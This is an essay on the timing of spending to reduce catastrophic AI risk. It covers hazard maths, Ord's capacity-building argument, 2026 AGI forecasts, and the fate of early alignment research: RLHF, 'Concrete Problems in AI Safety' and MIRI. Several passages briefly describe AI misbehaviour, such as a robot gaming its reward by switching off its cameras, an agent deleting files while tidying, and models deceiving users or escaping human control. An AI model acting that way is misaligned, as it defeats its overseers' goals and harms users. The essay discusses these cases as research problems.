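# When to Spend on Reducing AI Risk: Early Work, Later Work and Whether Safety Knowledge Accumulates

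## The choice between spending now and spending later

People who supply money and labour to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide when to use them. The catastrophe is usually an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. Work against it ranges from technical research on making models safer to training researchers and raising funds. Since at least 2014, philosophers, economists and grantmakers have argued over how much of this work to do before the dangerous systems exist and how much to leave until the danger is closer and easier to see. Their answers depend heavily on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and also on whether safety work done in one year still protects anyone in the next. AGI means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can, which older sources also call human-level AI.

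A foundation might have $100 million, no prospect of more, and no idea whether AGI is two years away or twenty-five. It can pay safety researchers this year, train new ones who will need several years before they do much on their own, or invest the money and give later. Any money still invested when an AI catastrophe happens will have done nothing to prevent it. If AGI arrives in two years, an assumed return of 5 percent a year after inflation will have turned the $100 million into about $110 million, and any trainees will still be in training. If AGI arrives in twenty-five years, the same return will have produced about $339 million, and research done this year may well concern kinds of AI that nobody runs any more.

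The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises the main considerations. Two of them favour working on near risks. People understand these better than distant risks, so they can target their work better, and only people alive now can act against near risks, whereas later people can deal with later ones. But later risks may be larger, and building capacity now could enlarge the whole effort. The entry recommends a mixture, which is sensible but doesn't help the foundation much, because it still has to choose the proportions. Separating near risks from later ones is also difficult with AI. A funder can sort asteroid defence and climate policy by when the harm is likely to come, but the same AI risk could be near or far, and the funder has to commit money before finding out which.

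### Adding up danger over time

To compare spending a dollar now with spending it in ten years, we need a way to add up the danger over the years in between. The usual tool is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The sum of the hazard rates over a period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

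In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives an example in which the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard H is then 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once. If it happens in March, the hazard in June no longer matters.

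The correction is trivial at low hazards but large at high ones. Gan borrows an example from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent over eighteen months of very fast development. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386, or 0.077 a month on average, nearly eight times the hazard in the first example. If safety work halves the hazard throughout, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 50 in the dangerous case and from about 11 percent to about 6 in the milder one. The same proportional improvement lowers the probability far more when the danger is high, which is one reason the timing of protection matters so much.

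The formula doesn't give the cost of reducing H. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, so anyone who models the timing of spending has to guess how much a million dollars lowers H.

### What the money buys

Direct work is work on the risk itself, such as a technique for making a model safer. In a village that expects a flood, direct work is filling sandbags. Capacity building is work that makes later direct work larger or better, such as training, recruitment and fundraising. A villager who spends the morning phoning neighbours and borrowing shovels has filled no bags by noon, and may have helped to fill far more by evening, provided the river waits until evening. Capacity building also includes course setting, which means finding and correcting the direction of a long effort. (Somebody should check which bank is going to flood.)

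A single grant often funds both direct work and capacity building. A foundation that pays a doctoral student to study how models deceive their users gets a thesis, which is direct work, and a trained researcher, who adds to the field's capacity. The distinction is still useful because the two help at different times. The thesis might help as soon as it is finished, while the researcher, if there is enough time, will produce most of their work over the following decades.

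Both kinds of work have diminishing returns: each extra dollar spent in the same period achieves less than the one before. A foundation that tried to spend its whole $100 million in one year would start with the strongest researchers and projects and end up funding much weaker ones. By the next year, there may be newly trained people and new models to study, so more money could be spent well.

Depreciation is the rate at which safety knowledge stops being useful. Some of the loss is ordinary forgetting, as when a research team breaks up and nobody else knows how to run its experiments. The rest of the loss comes from changes in AI systems, since a method for inspecting one model design may fail on the next. If knowledge depreciates at 10 percent a year, about a third of it is still useful after ten years. At 50 percent a year, an eighth is still useful after three years.

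### Guards and walls

A town that fears attack can hire a guard or build a wall. The guard protects the town only while it pays the wages, but the wall keeps protecting it after the building work ends, until the wall decays.

Models of safety spending treat it as either a flow or a stock. Under the flow assumption, spending lowers the hazard only in the period in which it is spent, just as a guard's wages buy protection only while the guard is on duty. Under the stock assumption, spending adds to knowledge that lowers the hazard in every later period, though some of that knowledge may lose its value over time. Gan makes the stock assumption, that methods for aligning AI models (getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend), examining their internal workings and testing them will keep reducing the risk from later, stronger models.

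Some safety work seems to protect only while it is being funded, and some keeps protecting afterwards. Staff who read the logs of a company's AI agents, looking for misbehaviour, provide little protection once the company stops paying them. A training method that makes models more honest, and that still works on the next generation, provides much more lasting protection. Plenty of work falls in between. Testers who probe one model for dangerous abilities protect against that model, but they also learn how to test, and some of that knowledge carries over to later models. The difference is partly one of degree, because lasting protection can depreciate, and a method that stops working within a year is no better than staff hired for a year. Whether a modeller assumes that protection lasts or ends with the funding can change the best date to spend, sometimes by a lot.

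### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. On 10 November, in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They all expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median date for the first general AI system is November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey run from 20 April to 11 May, found much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert said 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters,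 people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80 percent likely.

This gap comes mostly from disagreement about the pace of progress, and less from differing definitions. The institute's panel had to imagine an AI that outperforms the 90th percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Lifland and colleagues think AI may be "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" before 2028, which is an even higher bar for ability. The institute also asked when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could add a delay, but that delay would have to be very long to account for two decades.

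Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model from the AI company Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. A funder should probably give the 2050 median less weight as a result, but it would be a mistake to rule out late arrival, because eighteen months of forecasting errors are weak evidence about an event that might be decades away.

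The AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly because of one finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI itself. The speedup estimate is rough. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that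 METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace METR's reasoning.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Overall capability is the product of computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. But finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes Cotra's guess to about ten. Cotra calls the number very uncertain, though staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve. For funders, it matters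 whether safety researchers get the same help, because if they do, a year of safety work close to AGI could contain many years' worth of present-day research.

Forecast dates have been unstable. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) barely changed the forecasts and judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very rapid progress. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of that scenario. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. A foundation that fixed a ten-year spending plan in August would have had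 good reason to reconsider it before the end of the year.

Analyses of the choice differ in when they expect AGI and in whether they treat safety spending as protecting only while it continues, like a guard, or as providing lasting protection, like a wall. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2014 for building capacity first and leaving most direct work until later, and the fate of alignment research from before 2020 is evidence on whether early work tends to miss its target. Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model concerns how to divide effort between preparing for an early arrival of AGI and preparing for a late one. The literature on patient philanthropy raises the question of whether the case for investing now and giving later holds when the risk could arrive before the money does. Michael Dickens, and separately Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, worked out spending schedules for a funder who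 faces AGI, and the main question about these schedules is which assumptions drive them. The spending record of funders and laboratories from 2015 to 2026 shows how far practice matched any of this advice. Gan's models of November 2026 consider the decision inside a laboratory, where the scarce resource is computing power and the question is when in development to turn it over to safety research.

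## Ord's 2014 argument: direct work later, capacity building first

Unlike money, a researcher's labour can't be saved and used later. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considered what people should do in the early years if the danger is probably decades away. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential.) Ord argued that most direct work is worth more later, and that people should first build the capacity to do it. The essay has no equations and sorts the considerations into five effects. Nearsightedness is a reason to wait. Course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth are reasons to start early, though only serial depth is a reason to start early on the direct work itself.

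### Nearsightedness

The further off a threat is, the less we know about its form, so work on it now is more likely to be misdirected. Ord imagines someone who takes AI to be the largest existential risk and spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. They may then learn that another risk or another part of the AI problem mattered more, that policy would have done more good than technical research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thinks we can blame this person for leaving so much to luck, even though we can't blame them for failing to foresee the future.

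Ord judged it "quite plausible", without measuring it, that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research later. This is less extreme than it sounds because it combines several possible losses. The research might address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, duplicate what others were going to do, or use up effort that later tools would save. For example, if each of these four losses independently removed 45 percent of the value, about 9 percent (0.55⁴) would remain. If only two applied, about 30 percent would remain.

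As the threat gets closer, less work is misdirected, because researchers can see the systems they are worried about. But much of it could still be duplicated, because other people (or machines) could do an enormous amount of work before the deadline, even if it is only a few years off.

### What to do with the early years

Even with nearsightedness, the early years are worth using. *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* makes a good argument against a related idea, that we should hurry towards the last years before AGI because the most useful safety work can only happen then. It compares this to having every safety researcher hibernate until those years arrive, which is strictly worse than having them do what they can now and carry on afterwards. Ord thinks capacity building is usually the best use of the early years.

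Course setting is worth more the earlier people do it, because a wrong direction wastes effort every year until someone corrects it. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists against one particular risk when it should be training people with more general skills. If the effort lasts thirty years, correcting the mistake in year two prevents twenty-eight years of misdirected training, while correcting it in year twenty prevents ten. Ord counted the essay itself as course setting.

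Self-improvement works in much the same way. A student who wants a degree should get it at the start of their career, when they have decades left to use it. Ord also includes better time management, political influence, more efficient organisations and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse. An improvement qualifies only if it lasts and needs little upkeep, so the argument is weaker for skills that go out of date quickly.

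Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. The simplest way is to earn money and invest it. At a few percent a year after inflation, the money might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Fundraising can grow faster until the most willing donors have given. Ord's most important example is movement building, in which people persuade others to join and some of those new members recruit more. He thought an early hour of this "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later.

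Capacity that grows at a rate r becomes (1 + r)^t times as large after t years, so a hundredfold increase over thirty years needs growth of only about 17 percent a year. Ord expected double-digit growth to be possible until most of the people who are easy to reach or naturally interested had joined. After that the movement reaches a plateau. An early recruiter may only have brought the plateau forward by a year or two, which is still useful but isn't a hundredfold return. For a movement that will spend most of its time on the plateau, Ord suggests treating growth as a one-off improvement, like an organisation going from raising $10,000 a year to being able to raise $1 million.

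### Serial depth

Serial depth is the number of research stages that people must do one after another and can't speed up by adding more people, just as builders must finish the ninth floor of a skyscraper before they start the tenth. If research against a risk has many such stages, somebody has to begin early, no matter how unclear the target is.

Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. People obviously shouldn't save all their research labour for the final year, but he couldn't tell how many years ahead the work needs to start. His examples from business suggested a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how the gain from starting early compares with the loss from picking the wrong problem.

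The alignment researcher Nate Soares uses a much longer delay in *A note about differential technological development*. In his toy model, making an AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take twenty-five years from start to finish. If AGI is twenty-six years away and something brings it forward by two years, the effort fails, even if all 900 parallel person-years get done. Recruiting people in year ten doesn't help, because the long pieces had to start in the first year.

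The range from a couple of years to twenty-five is wide enough to support almost any policy, and Soares chose twenty-five as an illustration, not an estimate. But there are reasons to expect at least some serial depth. Epoch AI explains in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and recombine the results. Epoch AI also notes that AI experiments have serial depth, so even a very large supply of automated researchers would have to wait for some results before choosing what to try next.

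### The order of work

Ord thinks nearsightedness does less harm to money, political influence, supporters and earning potential because they are useful against more than one threat. If a funder saves for AI safety and later decides that engineered pandemics are the bigger danger, the money can fund vaccine research just as well. A thesis on the wrong risk is much harder to reuse. Supporters probably fall somewhere in between, because some people who joined to work on AI won't want to switch.

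Ord therefore suggested that the best career advice might change over the coming decades. People would first help with movement building or course setting, then gather flexible resources, and finally do specialist technical work. He recommended giving more weight to capacity building "over the next decade" and leaving more of the direct research for later decades.

He also thought it quite plausible that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. Combined with the tenth for early direct research, this would make an hour of capacity building in 2014 worth a hundred hours of direct research. Even if both numbers are too strong by a factor of three, an hour of capacity building would still be worth about eleven hours of research.

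Ord allows for some early direct research. People may need it to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter. It may give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, who could eventually do far more work than the founders. It also helps to raise funds and keep a movement together, because few people will stay long in one that deals only in abstractions. In each case, Ord says, the research is justified by its effects on course setting, self-improvement or growth.

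This exception is so wide that someone could defend almost any research project as good for recruitment, which makes the thesis hard to test against what people actually did. The exception still helps in choosing between projects. In the early years, an experiment that shows people whether a danger is real may be better than a technique for the final systems, even if nobody ever uses the experiment's code.

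A commenter on Ord's essay argued in July 2014 that a movement doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while one that mostly discusses research attracts people who enjoy the discussion. The commenter also said that trying things teaches lessons that planning can't, and that a movement which saves its effort for later may have disbanded by then. The choice between direct work and capacity building may therefore be partly false, because doing the work is one of the main ways to build capacity. That seems right for a small field, though it doesn't justify spending most of the field's time on research that is unlikely to be useful.

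### When growth comes too fast

Ord warned that a fast-growing movement could fill up with noise, lose its core values or become more likely to collapse. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists similar dangers and suggests subtracting them from the expected growth rate. This is fine for comparing averages, but it can hide the range of outcomes a funder's money might produce.

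Suppose one field grows by 30 percent a year but has a 15 percent chance each year of collapsing completely. Its expected growth is 1.3 × 0.85 = 1.105, or 10.5 percent a year. A more careful field grows by 10.5 percent a year and never collapses. After ten years, both have an expected size of about 2.7 times the original. But the fast field has only a 20 percent chance of still existing, in which case it is nearly fourteen times its original size. Since safety work has diminishing returns, certain growth to 2.7 times the original size is worth much more than a 20 percent chance of growth to fourteen times. If the fast growth itself causes the collapses, which is what Ord was worried about, the field can do better by slowing down.

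Growth also has to stop being the main activity at some point. If an hour of recruiting were always worth more than an hour of research, everyone would recruit and the research would never happen. Recruits matter only because of the direct work they eventually do, so the switch to that work has to come early enough for them to learn the job and then do it.

Whether the movement got this balance right is still a matter of opinion. When the EA Forum reopened discussion of the essay in January 2026, one commenter argued that the previous decade should have had more community growth and less research, since the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. Ord gives some encouraging examples of growth. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years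 ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord picked these examples with hindsight, and people rarely write essays about movements that failed to grow.

### If the interval is short

Ord assumed that 25 to 35 years remained before most of the risk from AI would occur. He took the figure from a survey that Müller and Bostrom describe in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They questioned 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The median respondent expected a 50 percent chance by 2040 of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among the 29 highly cited AI researchers who replied, the median date was 2050.

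Ord's phrasing makes it easy to forget that a 50 percent chance by 2040 includes a substantial chance of earlier dates. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2022, eight years after the essay. Müller and Bostrom also warned that AI predictions tend to cluster around twenty-five years away, regardless of when they are made. A portfolio planned around the median date would have done little if advanced AI arrived early. Cotton-Barratt modelled this problem in 2015, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*.

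Ord's "next decade" ended in 2024, so someone who accepts the whole essay should expect the balance to have moved towards direct work by now. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He put the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five.

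A short interval hurts growth most. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. The table shows how large one unit of capacity becomes at constant growth rates. It includes 17 percent because that rate roughly matches Ord's hundredfold figure.

| Growth per year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
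| 10% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 17% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 111 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 808 |

(The 808 is mostly a reminder that movements level off.) Even the small numbers on the left are too high, because recruits need time to become useful. A recruit who spends four years on a doctorate has one year left for trained work in a five-year interval. Invested money usually grows even more slowly.

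Direct work, meanwhile, may lose less to nearsightedness, since the dangerous systems will probably look more like the ones researchers already have. A reply to *Broad Timelines* argues for concentrating on early arrival because it is easier to aim at a world in which less has changed. Suppose, for illustration, that with five years left an hour of capacity building yields two later hours, and an hour of direct research now is worth half an hour later. The ratio is then four to one, compared with a hundred to one on Ord's 2014 figures. A gifted researcher who is hopeless at recruiting should probably recruit anyway at a hundred to one, but should almost certainly do research at four to one.

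On a short schedule, course setting keeps more of its value than growth does. Checking the direction of a five-year effort might take only a month and can still save years. Serial depth matters more than before, because anything that needs four years of consecutive stages has to start almost immediately. Money remains flexible but becomes hard to use. Forethought expects a shortage of skilled people, and expects that funders would struggle to place tens of billions of dollars usefully. For reducing the risk of AI takeover, it concludes that direct work probably does most good if AI research becomes fully automated near the early end of a two-to-ten-year range, and that money does most good near the later end.

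### If AI does the later work

A short interval could still contain an enormous amount of research. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 Forethought memo, revives the case for waiting on these grounds. It covers strategy research, such as working out how AI will affect institutions. It recommends postponing any question that people won't need to answer until AI has increased the world's capacity for such research a hundredfold. The memo's guess is that this will take about five years, with a range from one and a half to fifteen. Working now on a question that can wait might then be worth orders of magnitude less than working on one that can't.

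Ord replied that this makes timing an important factor but "isn't a filter". If there is a 50 percent chance that AI does over a hundred times as much work on a question before the answer matters, and little extra work gets done otherwise, research on it now keeps about half its value. If the chance is 90 percent, it keeps about a tenth. With logarithmic returns, the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the work already done. A field should then put half as much total effort into the question in the 50 percent case as into an equally important one that AI won't answer, and a tenth as much in the 90 percent case.

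If nothing else reduced the value of early research, the tenfold discount that Ord found plausible in 2014 would require a 90 percent chance that AI will do the work later. He now thinks it is hard to be that confident. Outsiders may lack access to the best systems, people may need the answers sooner than expected, or AI may get good at engineering well before it gets good at philosophy. Cotton-Barratt disagreed in the same discussion, arguing that a probability above 90 percent is quite easy to justify for some questions. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

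The value of early work also depends on how later AI research combines with what humans already know. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two possibilities. If AI research simply adds to human research, a human contribution today is a small part of a huge total. If AI multiplies the understanding that researchers bring to it, because they have to direct and judge its output, then a unit of understanding built today might be worth ten units at the critical time. Nearsightedness is therefore a much stronger reason to wait in the additive case than in the multiplicative one. Both models are probably partly true, and the balance will differ between tasks such as running experiments and judging whether a safety argument makes sense.

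### Ord's more recent advice

Ord now gives more weight to neglectedness, which wasn't among his five effects. He thinks direct work is more valuable now because AI safety is more neglected than it is likely to be later. In some cases, he thinks this gain is larger than the value a slow project loses because it might finish too late. A commenter had raised a version of this point the day after the 2014 essay appeared on the EA Forum.

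The advantage of early work depends on uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. If safety knowledge accumulates without loss and AGI has a fixed date, a year of research adds the same amount to the final total whenever someone does it, unless early work also speeds up later work. But if AGI might arrive in either ten years or fifty, and most research will happen after the first twenty, only the early research helps in the ten-year case, and it matters a lot because there is so little of it. The advantage also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates. If research protected people only while it was going on, research done before the danger existed would achieve nothing, and Ord's advice to wait would be obviously right.

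Ord still thinks slow projects can be worthwhile. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, so a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years removes about a fifth of its expected value. That loss is modest, since someone's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

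In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, but he rejected the advice that everyone should do only work that produces results within a year or two. He would rather have different people specialise in different time intervals, so that the field is ready for several. In his 2014 essay, he proposed that people change their work as the decades pass. On these newer forecasts there may not be decades, so the field has to do more of these kinds of work at once.

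## What became of alignment research done before 2020

Ord never measured how much value early research loses, but we can now compare his guess of a tenth with some history. Developers have built general-purpose AI systems, and we can see which early safety research they apply to those systems.

Cotton-Barratt once planned a more systematic test. In the mid-2010s the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, recommended a grant of $119,670 for a model of which safety projects to fund. According to the institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, he meant to estimate nearsightedness from old predictions about how people would deal with coming problems. The summary gives no estimate, but it includes his view at the time that superintelligent systems were probably many years away and that developers wouldn't build them with "the same architectures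 we use today".

He was about half right. Most language models now use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. But developers still train neural networks by gradient descent, which means adjusting a network's internal numbers in many small steps that reduce its errors. Research was therefore more likely to remain useful if it depended only on training by gradient descent than if it depended on the details of a 2015 network.

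Early research can be useful even if nobody uses its methods. Its concepts may help later researchers know what to look for, which is a form of course setting, and the people who do it may go on to do better work. But nearsightedness is the risk that early direct work is misdirected, so the most direct test of it is whether developers still use the methods. If the methods fell out of use but the researchers went on to do better work, that would support Ord's view that early research is worth doing mostly for its side effects.

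### Learning from human preferences

The early alignment work that has most clearly lasted is a way of training AI on people's choices between two examples of its behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise when done well but can't easily define, such as scrambling an egg. In their method, an agent acts in a simulated world, and a person picks the better of two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then trains to maximise the predicted reward, which produces new clips for people to compare.

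The reward model gives each clip a total score. If the scores are R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will choose the first clip with probability e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)). A clip that scores one point higher than its rival should therefore win about 73 percent of the time. (The researchers also assumed that people answer at random in a tenth of cases, which lowers this to about 71 percent.)

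Christiano and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Other researchers had published similar methods for much simpler tasks by 2012, and the formula for predicting choices dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues made the method work with deep neural networks without taking too much of people's time.

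None of this was about language models, but the method transferred to them because it only requires two outputs that a person can compare, whether backflips or paragraphs. Other parts of the 2017 work have held up less well. The team chose which clips to show people by looking for disagreement among several reward models, which made the results worse on some tasks even in its own tests.

Developers now call the general approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used it to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, and have since added other kinds of feedback, including judgments by AI models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found that 39 percent of the leading companies' public safety papers were about improving human feedback. The algorithm is a good example of a stock because developers can keep reusing it, while the comparisons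 used in training are closer to a flow because developers need new ones as models change and take on new tasks.

The transfer took about seven years. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says that he first wrote about the subject in 2015. A prototype with the language models of mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up, and his team at OpenAI finished its first full language project in 2019. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Seven years is more serial depth than the couple of years in Ord's business examples, though far less than the twenty-five in Soares's toy model. The work didn't have to start that early, however, because part of the delay was a wait for better language models, which safety researchers couldn't have shortened.

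Christiano's view of timing is close to Ord's. He expects the great majority of effective safety work to come once people can study systems much closer to posing a risk. He defends the early work on RLHF partly because more ambitious methods need the same ingredients, and partly because researchers learn more about a basic method's failures by building it than by arguing about it.

Continued use also doesn't show that a method protects against catastrophe. RLHF trains a model to produce what people rate highly, which is a problem when the work is too difficult for them to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect at any given moment without the field being able to tell. So RLHF passes the test of nearsightedness, because the research reached the right kind of system, but it may still fail to protect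 against catastrophe.

### A list of problems

A year before the preference paper, two of its authors had helped to write a list of safety problems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a machine learning system might cause accidents, and illustrated them with an office cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
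- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot has to decide what to throw away, but can't ask about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out new mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned to clean offices, and somebody puts it to work in a factory.

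In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues assumed little about future AI. They discussed systems that learn from rewards or labelled examples, and chose problems that researchers could already experiment on. They thought that talk of extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents tended to become speculative and imprecise.

The problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) have lasted better than its proposed solutions. To limit side effects, the paper suggested penalising a robot for changing its surroundings, but noted that such a robot might also try to stop everybody else from changing anything. It also suggested penalising a robot for having too much influence, measured by how precisely it could control its environment. On that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence. Neither idea became a standard part of training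 language models. But an AI agent that deletes someone's files while tidying a folder has the same fault as the paper's robot that knocks over a vase in its way, and the paper's description of reward hacking applies directly to language models.

The 2016 paper did well as course setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for extending the preference method, builds explicitly on its problem definitions. Richard Ngo's retrospective *What just happened?* treats the 2016 paper as an early step in alignment's shift towards experiments. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) goes further, saying that work on alignment, interpretability and control (limiting the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned) emerged from this agenda. That overstates the paper's influence, since interpretability isn't one of its five problems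 and people were writing about alignment well before 2016.

It is also hard to know how much the list changed what people did. Christiano worked on both the list and the preference method, and had written about learning from human judgments the year before the list appeared, so he would presumably have pursued the method anyway. The list may have mattered more to researchers outside this small group, who needed to be told that there were problems they could work on with ordinary tools. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real-world cases and found aspects that the existing frameworks didn't handle well. The list was useful as a starting point for these corrections, but needing them after eight years is also some evidence of nearsightedness.

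### MIRI's mathematics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000, tried to avoid nearsightedness by working more abstractly. Little was known about how future systems would work, so MIRI worked on basic theory that might be useful whatever they looked like. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. The problems also had to be open to immediate progress, neglected by others, specific to alignment and too dangerous to leave to AI.

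One problem was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to prove. Another was how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Soares and Fallenstein compared their task with Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess. Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No machine could do this, but the description gave engineers the concepts they needed to build practical programs. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for intelligence in general, and acknowledged that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant.

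A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* objected that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The reader was mostly right. A language model's knowledge of the world and its way of making decisions are mixed together in one network, so it isn't obvious how to apply a theorem about ideal decision-making to it. MIRI's problems were general enough to stay relevant when the architecture changed, but that didn't make the answers usable on language models.

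MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning systems, which was to take roughly half of the researchers' time. In 2017 the institute changed direction and looked for a new way to build AI without gradient descent. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that this project had "largely failed". Soares couldn't tell whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or the team had done the work badly. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave up partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left.

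This verdict applied to the 2017 project, though people sometimes take it as covering all of MIRI's mathematics. The project is also an imperfect example of nearsightedness, because MIRI knew in 2017 that deep learning was already dominant. The researchers hoped to change what developers built by offering an alternative that would be easier to align, so they wouldn't necessarily have dropped the project even with better forecasts of AI architectures.

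MIRI's later assessments are harsher. In January, MIRI (2024) wrote that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and put policy and communications ahead of research. In December, it said that progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". By June 2026, its technical governance team had six papers at a machine learning workshop, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). MIRI had focused on building communities from about 2006 to 2012 and moved to technical research in 2013, a year before Ord advised people to spend longer on this kind of capacity building.

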